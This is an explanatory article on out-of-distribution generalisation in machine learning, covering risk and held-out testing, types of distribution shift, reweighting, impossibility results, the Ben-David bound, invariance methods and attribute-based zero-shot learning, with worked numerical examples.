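# Out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning, and its relation to compositional, zero-shot and few-shot generalisation

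## Training data, test data and what it means to generalise

In machine learning, a model generalises when it does well on data it was not trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the harder case where the new data also differ in kind from the training data, such as sketches when the model learned from photographs, or scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Zero-shot generalisation means doing a task with no labelled examples of it, few-shot generalisation means doing it with only a handful, and compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. These four terms mean different things, though many writers use them almost interchangeably, and distinguishing them requires a little vocabulary from statistics.

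Generalisation matters because models are almost never deployed on data exactly like their training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give two motivating examples, though they measure neither: medical systems used with patients and imaging hardware unlike those in the training cohort, and self-driving cars in weather and traffic that no finite training set could list. People seem to cope with such novelty better than machines do. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, write that humans excel at learning from a few examples and at handling unfamiliar data, and they credit common-sense expectations that people get from evolution, experience or both. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not test the human advantage with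 an experiment of its own.

### A classifier for cats and dogs

Suppose someone wants a program that classifies pictures as "cat" or "dog". The rules are too hard to write by hand, so they collect pictures, attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and use an algorithm to search for a function that reproduces the labels. That function is the model, and it is also called a classifier because its outputs are categories. If the model is a neural network, it has many adjustable values, called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs match the labels.

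Now suppose the collection contains only photographs of cats, photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. After training, the classifier receives three new pictures: a sketch of a dog, an oil painting of a dog, and a picture of a zebra. What should it do with each?

The training set doesn't determine the right label for the sketch. "Dog" seems obvious because the training set included both dogs and sketches, but every sketch in it was labelled "cat". A function that returns "cat" for any line drawing, and classifies by animal only in photographs, fits the training set exactly as well as a function that always classifies by animal. The oil painting shows a familiar animal in a medium that is absent from the training set. The zebra cannot be labelled correctly, because the function can return only "cat" or "dog". Most people will rightly feel that these three tests are not equally fair, but explaining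 why requires definitions.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a similar but simpler example, in which the training set contains photographs of cats and dogs and the test set contains only cartoons of them. It warns that such a difference can cause trouble without "a coherent plan for how to adapt to the new domain".

### Distributions, loss and risk

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) explains the standard framework to non-specialists. The framework starts from a probability distribution P over pairs of an input X and a label Y. For the classifier, P determines how likely each kind of labelled picture is to turn up. Nobody can write P down, because it is an idealisation of whatever process supplies the pictures, including the particular cameras, pet owners and website involved. The framework puts no restriction on the shape of P and allows for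 noise. Human labellers make mistakes and some inputs are inherently ambiguous, so the same blurry picture may be labelled "cat" on one occasion and "dog" on another.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it assigns non-zero probability. When the inputs are pictures represented as grids of pixels, nobody can specify exactly which grids belong to that set, so it is often easier to describe each picture by a few attributes, such as the animal and the medium. Described by these two attributes, the support of the training distribution has three members: cat photograph, dog photograph and cat sketch.

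A loss function puts a cost on each answer. The simplest, the 0-1 loss, charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a function f is its average loss over the distribution,

R(f) = E[ℓ(X, Y, f(X))],

where ℓ is the loss and E stands for the expected value, that is, the average over draws from P. With the 0-1 loss, the risk is simply the probability that f gets a fresh picture wrong.

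Suppose the training distribution consists of 45% cat photographs, 45% dog photographs and 10% cat sketches, and a classifier errs on 2% of either kind of photograph and on 20% of the sketches. Its risk is 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 2% + 0.10 × 20%, or 3.8%. If half the pictures are instead cat sketches and the rest are split evenly between cat and dog photographs, the same classifier, with the same parameters, has a risk of 11%. Risk depends on both the function and the distribution, so a reported error rate is incomplete unless it specifies which data it refers to.

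If P were known, there would be nothing to learn. The best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, would just return whichever label is more probable given the picture. Since P is unknown, nobody can compute that classifier, or even the risk of any other one. What a practitioner can compute is the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ, f(xₙ))],

which statisticians call the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from some set of candidate functions, the one that makes this average smallest. It is the ordinary way to train a model with labels. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) justifies it by the law of large numbers: the average over a growing sample of independent draws converges to the expected value, so there is "some hope" that a function with low empirical risk also has low risk.

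A low empirical risk does not guarantee a low risk. A lookup table that stores every training picture with its label has an empirical risk of zero, but it can only guess the label of a new picture. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf therefore define good generalisation as a small gap between the empirical risk and the risk. By this definition, even a useless classifier that answers "cat" to every picture generalises very well, because its error is about the same on old pictures as on new ones. In discussions of OOD generalisation, "good generalisation" usually has the stricter meaning of a low error on the new data.

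### What a held-out test set measures

The law of large numbers requires draws that are independent of each other and come from one distribution. The i.i.d. assumption ("independent and identically distributed") is that training and test examples all meet this condition. How plausible this is depends on the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider it safe for a large collection of handwritten digits from many writers, but badly wrong for drug discovery. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists choose carefully which compounds to test, and the compounds with known labels are nothing like a random sample of all compounds. A footnote in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* goes further and calls independence "often unclear and typically not satisfied" in practice.

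Where the assumption does hold, we can measure risk easily and very well by setting aside some of the labelled examples before training and counting the classifier's mistakes on them afterwards. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

The training algorithm chose f because it did well on the training set, so the error there is biased and usually too low. The held-out examples played no part in that choice. With f fixed, each one is like the toss of a coin that lands on "mistake" with probability R(f), and the share of mistakes is an ordinary sample average. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates how many examples are needed. The standard deviation of the measured error is at most √(0.25/n), which is one percentage point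 for n = 2,500. About 10,000 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the measured error is within one point of the true error. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no large-sample approximation, raises that to about 15,000. Neither figure depends on the size of the network or on how many different pictures the world contains.

The guarantee holds for one classifier tested once. If a researcher evaluates twenty classifiers on the same test set and each has a 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance that at least one score is misleading is about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. The problem is worse when the researcher designs the second model after seeing the first one's score, because the test set has then influenced the choice of function, which holding it out was meant to prevent.

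### Data from somewhere else

Everything so far concerns a single distribution. Let Q be the distribution of the pictures that the classifier meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the risk under Q as a sum:

risk under Q = risk under P + Δ,

where Δ is the price of changing distributions. A held-out test set from P estimates the first term. It carries no information about Δ, and a test set a hundred times larger carries no more. It would only give the first term to another decimal place.

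We can sometimes calculate Δ from errors already recorded. In the example with invented numbers, the second stream of pictures contained the same three kinds in different proportions, so anyone who had recorded the error for each kind could have worked out the 11% in advance by reweighting those errors. This isn't possible for oil paintings, because there is no recorded error for them.

Zhao proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee a low error from the training data alone if a set A of inputs has probability zero under the training distribution but positive probability in use, and nothing constrains the labels on A. The proof compares two worlds whose labelling rules agree everywhere outside A and are opposite on A. If A is the set of oil paintings, for example, an oil painting of a dog is labelled "dog" in one world and "cat" in the other. Both worlds produce the same training data,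 so a learner that has only those data must return the same classifier in both. For each painting, that classifier is wrong in one of the two worlds, so the learner cannot guarantee a low error in both.

Nobody thinks the second world is ours, but we rule it out using knowledge of what painters do, which the photographs and sketches did not supply. The proof depends on the condition that the labels on A are unconstrained. If we assume instead, for instance, that the medium never alters which animal a picture shows, generalisation is no longer impossible, though a learner still has to make use of the assumption. Zhao likewise concludes that OOD generalisation is possible only given some relation between the training data and the data in use, and that theory can at most make that relation explicit. Ilievski and colleagues report that the mathematical theories of generalisation deal with the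 i.i.d. case, and that no guarantee exists beyond it in general.

An introductory text from Princeton University says that a fitted model's predictions are "valid only for data points from the same distribution". In a deep-learning lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer says it is "never true in the real world" that the training and test distributions are equal. The Princeton sentence is best read as a statement about guarantees, because taken literally the two statements would mean that no real-world prediction is valid, and people often get good answers from these models. A model may still do well on data from a different distribution, but without a guarantee one has to test it on such data or give a reason to expect it to do well.

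### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

The cat and dog classifier had one training set, but most current models are trained on several in sequence. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very broad collection of data, usually gathered from the web, with a general objective such as predicting the next word of a text or matching pictures to their captions. The result is often called a foundation model. In fine-tuning, the same developers or others continue the training on a smaller collection for a particular purpose. In prompting, the user puts an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, into the model's input, which affects the output without changing the model's parameters. Zhao compares such examples to a tiny dataset from the target task. They can convey a labelling convention or an output format, but unrepresentative examples can just as easily lead the model to the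 wrong rule.

The phrase "the training data" is ambiguous when a model is trained in stages. Suppose the cat and dog classifier was pretrained on pictures from the web, including many dog sketches, oil paintings and pictures of zebras, and the three piles of pictures were only its fine-tuning set. A correct answer on the dog sketch would be much less surprising than if the network had been trained from scratch on those same three piles. It is safer to use "training distribution" to cover every stage, including pretraining.

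Wang and colleagues propose giving each training stage its own distribution and support, so that an input can be inside the support of one stage but outside that of another. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining may well have covered similar text while the later training on instructions did not. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow instructions rather than lacked knowledge, so more programming data would be the wrong remedy.

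The scheme depends on good information about each stage, but many developers disclose little or nothing about their pretraining data. Zhao describes this data as a weighted mixture of many sources. The variety makes more inputs familiar to the model, but outsiders can't tell what the mixture covers, so a model may look robust on a benchmark (a standard test set with a scoring rule) merely because the benchmark resembles something in the mixture. Breadth also has limits. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes even extremely large models as bounded by their training data and prone to confident mistakes on rare cases.

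One way to know whether test data are new to a model is to use a model small enough that its whole training set is known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a character-level language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. It then puts a single typo into each of a chosen share of the words, keeping the length of each word unchanged. Misspelt text is almost certainly new to this model, and the share of misspelt words controls how far the test data depart from the training data. The drawback is that the model is a toy, and typos would not be new to a model trained on much of the web.

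The same difficulty arises when testing people. Ilievski and colleagues point out that when people learn a new category from a few samples, they rely on a lifetime of regularities observed in nature. An adult who recognises a dog in a pencil sketch has usually seen many drawings before, so the sketch is no better a test of out-of-distribution generalisation for the adult than for a network pretrained on the web.

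## What counts as out of distribution

A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. By this definition, a test set with a slightly higher proportion of sketches than the training set is out of distribution, and so is a test set of oil paintings if the training set had none. These problems differ greatly in difficulty, so researchers also ask which part of the distribution has changed and whether the test inputs come from regions that the training data covered.

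### Which factor changes

The joint probability of an input x and a label y factors in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input. In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Moving from mostly photographs to mostly sketches is covariate shift, provided that each picture would still get the same label. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same: during an epidemic more of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu has the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. An example from the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) is a negative word that becomes slang for something good, so that the same sentence now deserves the opposite label.

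These types can overlap. Suppose 90% of patients with flu have a cough, and 10% of the others do. If 1% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 8%. If an epidemic raises the share with flu to 20%, the probability is 69%. The label shift has therefore changed p(y | x) too, and a classifier trained before the epidemic will diagnose flu too rarely. Krueger and colleagues (2020) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that a fixed p(x | y) is the more sensible assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. According to Zhao, the most common mistake is to name the shift without checking that the factor assumed to be stable is stable.

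### New regions and broken shortcuts

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, instead divide shifts into diversity shift and correlation shift. They assume that some features of the input, such as an animal's shape, determine the label, while others, such as the medium or the background, only accompany it. In diversity shift, the accompanying features take values that occur in only one of the two distributions. In correlation shift, the values occur in both but go with different labels. Correlation shift hurts a model that relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training without determining it.

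PACS, a dataset of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, shows diversity shift when researchers train on three of these domains and test on the fourth. Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in red or green, shows correlation shift because each colour predicts one label in training and the opposite label in the test.

With p for training and q for test, the two quantities are

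diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz,

where z is a value of the accompanying features, S contains the values that only one distribution has, and T contains those that both have. Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. Suppose colour is the only accompanying feature, half the digits are green in both distributions, and colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Then the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8. If training has only photographs and the test only oil paintings, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

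Nobody can list the features of real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples and estimate both quantities from its learned features. Most of the datasets they measured have mainly one kind of shift. Looking at the images doesn't reliably reveal the shift. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the photograph collection ImageNet, looks virtually the same as the original, yet networks do worse on it, and Ye and colleagues estimate that it has a non-trivial correlation shift.

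What counts as out of distribution also depends on how we describe the data. The cat and dog classifier in the previous section was trained on cat photographs, dog photographs and cat sketches. If we describe pictures by medium alone, a test set with dog sketches shows correlation shift, because sketches appeared in training, but only with the label "cat". If we describe them by animal and medium together, a dog sketch is outside the training support, because that pair had probability zero in training.

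### Reweighting, and where it stops working

A shift is mild when every kind of test input also occurs in training and only the proportions change. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of photographs and 60% of sketches. On a mix of 90% photographs and 10% sketches, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. On an even mix it falls to 77.5%, and anyone who knows the new mix can predict this drop.

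The same idea works for any loss ℓ, as long as p(y | x) is stable:

average loss under q = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each example has the weight q(x)/p(x). Here a photograph gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a sketch gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. A practitioner can use these weights to predict accuracy or to train a new model for the new mix. Weighting reduces precision, because a few examples get large weights. By the usual approximation, 10,000 weighted pictures give about as much precision as 3,600 unweighted ones. If sketches made up only 0.1% of the training data, the same 10,000 pictures would be equivalent to about 40.

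In the lecture slides *Advanced Machine Learning*, Mohri lists two conditions for this kind of correction: the support of q must lie inside the support of p, and the labelling function must be the same. The first condition fails if, for example, the test pictures are 40% photographs, 40% sketches and 20% oil paintings, and the training set has no oil paintings. The weight for an oil painting is then 0.2/0, which is undefined. After reweighting, the photographs and sketches contribute 62 percentage points to the overall accuracy. The oil paintings could add between 0 and 20 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, and the training data cannot narrow that range.

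Even inside the support, one has to estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) from samples, and Zhao remarks that doing so in high dimension is itself an out-of-distribution problem. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that two tasks can look identical from the training data even though reweighting greatly helps learning in one and badly damages it in the other. They also prove that the covariate shift assumption cannot guarantee successful learning by itself.

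### What training data cannot settle

The previous section used two imaginary worlds, with the same training data but opposite labels on an unseen region A, to show that no learner can guarantee a low error outside the support. We can also calculate how large the error must be. Let Q(A) be the probability of A in the test, and let f₁ and f₂ be the labelling rules of the two worlds. The learner returns the same classifier h in both. If there are only two possible labels, h is wrong about exactly one of the rules at each point of A. Therefore

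(error of h if f₁ is true) + (error of h if f₂ is true) ≥ Q(A),

and at least one of the two errors is Q(A)/2 or more. (A learner that uses randomness faces the same limit on average.) If 20% of the test pictures are oil paintings, then for every learner there is a rule, fully consistent with its training data, under which it gets at least 10% of the test pictures wrong. A larger network or more photographs would not change this. Neither would a pile of unlabelled oil paintings, because the paintings look the same under both rules.

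The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, extend the argument from two labelling rules to all of them. If there are ten possible inputs and the learner has seen seven with their labels, there are eight ways to label the other three. Whatever the learner predicts, it makes 1.5 mistakes on average over those eight possibilities, so every learner has the same average error of 50% on unseen inputs. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who compare algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each on held-out parts of the training data. One scientist then uses the algorithm that does best, and the other uses the one that does worst. The theorems give no a priori reason to prefer the first scientist's results.

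Some algorithms can still be better than others in practice. The average gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings are patternless, but nobody thinks the real world is like that. The theorems aren't specific to distribution shift, since they cover unseen inputs even when the training and test distributions are the same. They don't undermine the held-out test either, because if labels really were random, the measured error would almost certainly be near 50%.

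The no-free-lunch theorems rule out learning without assumptions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) distinguishes algorithms that take only data from algorithms that also take a model, meaning a set of candidate functions that somebody has chosen. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) also takes a model, and theory can justify it relative to that model. With enough data from the same distribution, and a set that is not too rich, ERM does nearly as well as the best function in the set. But no set of candidates is good in every situation, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) emphasises, so there is no absolute justification for choosing one.

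### The Ben-David bound

In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled ones from the target domain, where it will be used. A typical case in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, is a spam filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user, who has not marked any messages yet. They prove that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

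ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

where ε_T(h) is the error on the target and ε_S(h) the error on the source.

The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the probability that the pair disagrees on a source input and the probability that it disagrees on a target input. Disagreement between classifiers doesn't depend on the true labels, so unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence, with an added margin that shrinks as the samples grow. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

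To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with that smallest combined error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of d. Their disagreement on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 3%, the divergence is 0.2 and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 17%.

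A low source error, similar-looking domains (small d) and a rule that works in both (small λ) are together enough for a low target error. But the bound is only an upper limit, so the target error can be low even when d is large. Sketches are easy to tell from photographs, which can make d large, but a classifier may still do well on both. With a very flexible class H, d can approach its maximum of 2, and the bound then allows an error of 100%. Computing λ also requires target labels. This is a problem for methods that learn features in which the domains look alike, because those features reduce d but can also discard information that the label depends on. Zhao warns that λ may then rise.

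The rules f₁ and f₂ show where the bound depends on the assumption. If H contains both, they agree on the source but disagree on all of A in the target, so ½ d is at least Q(A) and the bound allows for mistakes on every oil painting. If H contains nothing close to f₂, d may be small, but λ is large if f₂ is true. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner without target labels needs both similar inputs and a good shared classifier. If either is missing, the guarantee no longer holds, even under covariate shift.

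### Is extrapolation the same as leaving the convex hull?

People often say that neural networks interpolate between training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate. The usual way to define these terms is with the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point counts as interpolation if it is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

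Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this definition fails for data such as images. They cite a theorem that, for points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero as d grows unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that is about 11 trillion points, and even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions. This happens because a point is outside the hull if it lies beyond all the training points in even one direction, and high-dimensional space has many directions.

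For real images, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images also falls towards zero as Balestriero and colleagues include more pixels. When they used 10 of the 512 internal features of a pretrained image network instead of pixels, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull on all three datasets. With 30 features, the figures were 14% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0% for CIFAR (small photographs) and 1% for ImageNet. Networks do very well on these ordinary test sets, so being outside the hull does not make an input hard.

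A new point can lie outside the convex hull of the known points and still be easy to predict. For example, if the known points all lie on a circle, a new point on the circle between two neighbours is outside their hull, however close the neighbours are. Its properties may still be very easy to guess from those of the known points.

Conversely, a point inside the hull can be hard to predict. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut connected regions out of the interior of 40 tabular datasets and tested models on the missing parts. They illustrate the problem with the function y = cos(x₁) × cos(x₂), where small gaps in the data do little harm, but a hole about as wide as the wave leaves no data to show the function's shape there. A model built from sums of smooth curves lost less performance in such holes than LightGBM, a strong method based on decision trees.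 Performance depended on both the size of the gap relative to the function's wiggles and the assumptions built into the model.

One can also define the hull over distributions instead of points. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, count any mixture of the training domains as interpolation. If the training domains are photographs and sketches, moving from a 90/10 mix to an even one is interpolation, which fits the reweighting example. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, likewise propose calling data OOD only when they lie outside the hull of the training domains. They trained networks to tell birds from cats in upright pictures and pictures rotated by 60°, then tested other angles. More training data reduced the error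 for small rotations, but for large ones the error did not fall steadily. Strictly speaking, though, even pictures rotated by 30° lie outside the hull, because they aren't a mixture of upright pictures and ones rotated by 60°. This hull suits its purpose better than one over points, but knowing that a test lies outside it still isn't enough to predict how hard the test will be.

### Invariance across training domains

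If generalising beyond the support requires an assumption, which one should it be? A popular choice is invariance: some relationship between the features and the label holds in every domain, and the training domains differ enough to reveal which one. (Compositional structure, where known parts determine unseen combinations, is another.)

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w on top of it. Writing R_e for the risk in training domain e, the method is to

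minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training domain.

In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9). The labels are noisy, so shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time in every domain. Colour does so 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. A classifier that uses colour and reports probabilities should report 80% confidence in one training domain and 90% in the other, so no single w is best in both. A classifier that uses shape should report 75% in every domain. The constraint therefore excludes colour, although colour is the better predictor in training.

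The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice developers fix w = 1 and add a penalty,

λ Σ_e ‖∇_w R_e(w∘Φ)‖² at w = 1,

which is zero when no small change to w would reduce the risk in any domain. (This λ is just the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with the Ben-David bound.)

Risk extrapolation (REx), the method of Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences in risk between domains:

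minimise Σ_e R_e + β × Var(R₁, …, R_m).

A classifier that uses only colour errs on 20% and 10% of digits in the two training domains, so its total is 0.30 + 0.0025β when risk is measured as error. One that uses only shape errs on 25% in both, for a total of 0.50, which is the lower of the two once β exceeds 80. The name comes from the geometry of mixtures. The test domain lies on the line through the two training domains, with weights of 8 and −7, but the negative weight means it isn't a mixture of them. The colour classifier's test error is therefore 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. A classifier with equal risks in the two training domains has the same risk everywhere on that line.

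On this task, ERM reached 17% test accuracy, IRM 67% and REx 69%, out of a possible 75%. The task favours IRM and REx because its designers built it around a single shortcut. Krueger and colleagues also mark some of their results as tuned on the test set. On DomainBed, a suite of more varied benchmarks, neither IRM nor REx reliably beat ERM.

Theory explains some of the disappointment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) contains a counterexample to the penalty version. An invariant feature is wrong 10% of the time in every domain, and a shortcut is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in another. The penalty version relies on the shortcut even more than ERM does, and still does after adding any number of domains where the shortcut is wrong less than 28% of the time. The exact version also needs more training domains than shortcut features in the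 linear setting of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). Otherwise, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses shortcuts and has a lower risk than the truly invariant one, so the method will select it. Image datasets usually have a handful of domains and far more possible shortcuts.

IRM also fails under pure covariate shift, where p(y | x) is the same in all domains, because the whole input is already invariant and the constraint excludes nothing. REx can help in that case, but it does badly when some domains have noisier labels than others, because it may equalise the risks by making predictions worse in the domains with cleaner labels. If colour predicts the label equally well in every training domain, neither method can distinguish it from shape.

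Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a more general negative result by studying a repeated game. In each round, an opponent presents a new mixture of domains, or an extrapolation with negative weights like those above, and the learner then updates. In both versions of the game, ERM, or ERM with added noise, achieves the best possible worst-case rate of improvement. A method can do better only if it makes a further, correct assumption about how the domains are related.

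### Models pretrained on the web

Everything above compares a test distribution with a known training distribution, but outsiders usually don't know the pretraining distribution of a model pretrained on the web. Checking whether test data falls outside the training distribution's support is also less useful for such a model, because the web contains a little of almost everything, including rare languages, bad spelling and odd formats. It is seldom safe to claim that some kind of text had probability zero, so the practical question is how rare it was.

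*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon as a severe shift that can make a language model's performance collapse abruptly. This is plausible for a model trained on one language, but for a web-trained model it depends on how much of the language or jargon the pretraining data included. The survey's main evidence of a drop comes from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, and concerns models trained on one domain and tested on another, so it does not show whether a web-trained model's performance would collapse.

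Models can struggle with kinds of input that appear in their training data. Misspelt text is common on the web, but *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that adding typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, greatly reduced accuracy. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of the latter's reasoning traces suggested that it had noticed the typos. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Some of the drop may also not reflect a failure to generalise, because a typo in a number or formula can make a question unanswerable.

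Zhao treats a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, answer formats and scoring rules, any of which can differ from what the model encounters in use. For example, a familiar chemistry question may require an unfamiliar answer format, or a judge may reward different qualities from those rewarded in training.

Calling a test OOD for such a model therefore requires specifying the data it is compared with, such as the data from one training stage, a particular benchmark, or everything published before a certain date. A date is the easiest to check, and it limits contamination (the presence of test material in the training data). But it establishes only that the text is new. For example, an algebra problem written last week may differ from thousands already on the web only in its numbers.

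## Zero-shot and few-shot generalisation

The cat and dog classifier could not label a zebra correctly because "zebra" was not one of its possible answers. Zero-shot learning began as an attempt to solve this problem. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) proposed giving a learner a description of a task instead of examples, and tried the idea on character recognition and drug discovery. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) aimed to predict labels "that were omitted from the training set".

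In this original sense, a class is unseen if the training set contains no example of it, but the learner gets some side information about the class, usually a list of attributes. Without side information, nothing would connect the word "zebra" to any picture. *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) argues that unseen classes are the normal case, because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and labelled image collections exist for very few of them. People can also recognise unseen classes from descriptions. *On the Element-Wise Representation and Reasoning in Zero-Shot Image Recognition* (Guo, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has never seen a zebra but can recognise one by combining the shape of a horse, the stripes of a tiger and the colours of a panda.

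### Recognising a zebra from its attributes

Suppose the training set has labelled pictures of horses, tigers, pigeons and other animals, but none of zebras, donkeys or wasps. Somebody writes down the attributes of the three unseen classes:

| Class | Striped | Hoofed | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | no |
| Donkey | no | yes | no |
| Wasp | yes | no | yes |

The training classes get a similar list. A practitioner then replaces each training label with its attributes, so that a picture of a tiger becomes an example of "striped, not hoofed, does not fly", and trains a separate detector for each attribute. For a new picture x, each detector returns the probability that its attribute is present. Lampert and colleagues' method, direct attribute prediction, combines these probabilities into a score for each class c,

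score(c) = [p(a₁ | x) × … × p(a_M | x)] / [p(a₁) × … × p(a_M)],

where a₁ to a_M are the values that the M attributes take for class c, and p(a₁) to p(a_M) are how common those values are among the training classes. The class with the highest score is the answer.

If we treat "yes" and "no" as equally common for every attribute, the denominator is the same for every class and we can ignore it. Say the detectors give a picture a 90% chance of stripes, an 80% chance of hooves and a 5% chance of flying. The scores are

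zebra: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684

donkey: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.076

wasp: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.009,

so the answer is "zebra", although no detector has ever processed a picture of one.

The denominator matters when an attribute is rare. Suppose only 10% of the training classes have stripes, and the model gives a blurry picture a 30% chance of showing them. The zebra and the donkey share their other attributes, so only the stripes can separate them. Without the denominator, the donkey scores 0.7 and the zebra 0.3. With it, the zebra scores 0.3/0.1 = 3 and the donkey 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, because a 30% chance of stripes is evidence for them when only 10% of classes have them.

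*Zero-shot Learning with Deep Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu, 2021) lists the assumptions behind the simpler version of the formula, including that attribute values are equally common, that classes are equally common, that every member of a class has exactly the listed attributes, and that the attributes are independent. Real attributes are often not independent. If the attribute list also contained "grazes", which nearly always goes with hooves, the formula would count the same evidence twice, turning odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a hoofed animal into 16 to 1.

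Individual animals also differ from the description of their class. *Attribute Attention for Semantic Disambiguation in Zero Shot Learning* (2019) gives the example of a spotted pig, which a classifier is likely to call a dalmatian because spots are much more typical of dalmatians. Even a correct attribute can look different between classes. Guo and colleagues note that a tail is hairy and straight on a horse but smooth and curly on a pig.

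A single detector mistake can lead to the wrong class if two classes differ in only one attribute, as the zebra and the donkey do here. But if there are 85 attributes and every two classes differ in at least 19 of them, the closest description is still the right one after any nine mistakes. Palatucci and colleagues use this idea to calculate how many training examples would make a correct answer likely. They assume the detectors are as accurate on the new class as on the training classes, which is doubtful under distribution shift. For example, a stripe detector trained only on tigers may respond to orange fur instead of stripes.

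Another test of the approach used brain scans from nine people as they each thought about 60 familiar things, such as a bear or a truck. The classifier learned from the scans for 58 of these things, then had to tell which of the other two a scan was for. When the attributes were people's answers to 218 questions such as "can you hold it?", it was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the attributes were statistics about which words occur together in text, accuracy fell to 69.7%. The quality of the side information therefore matters a great deal, even for a choice between two options.

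### Standard datasets and a flawed split

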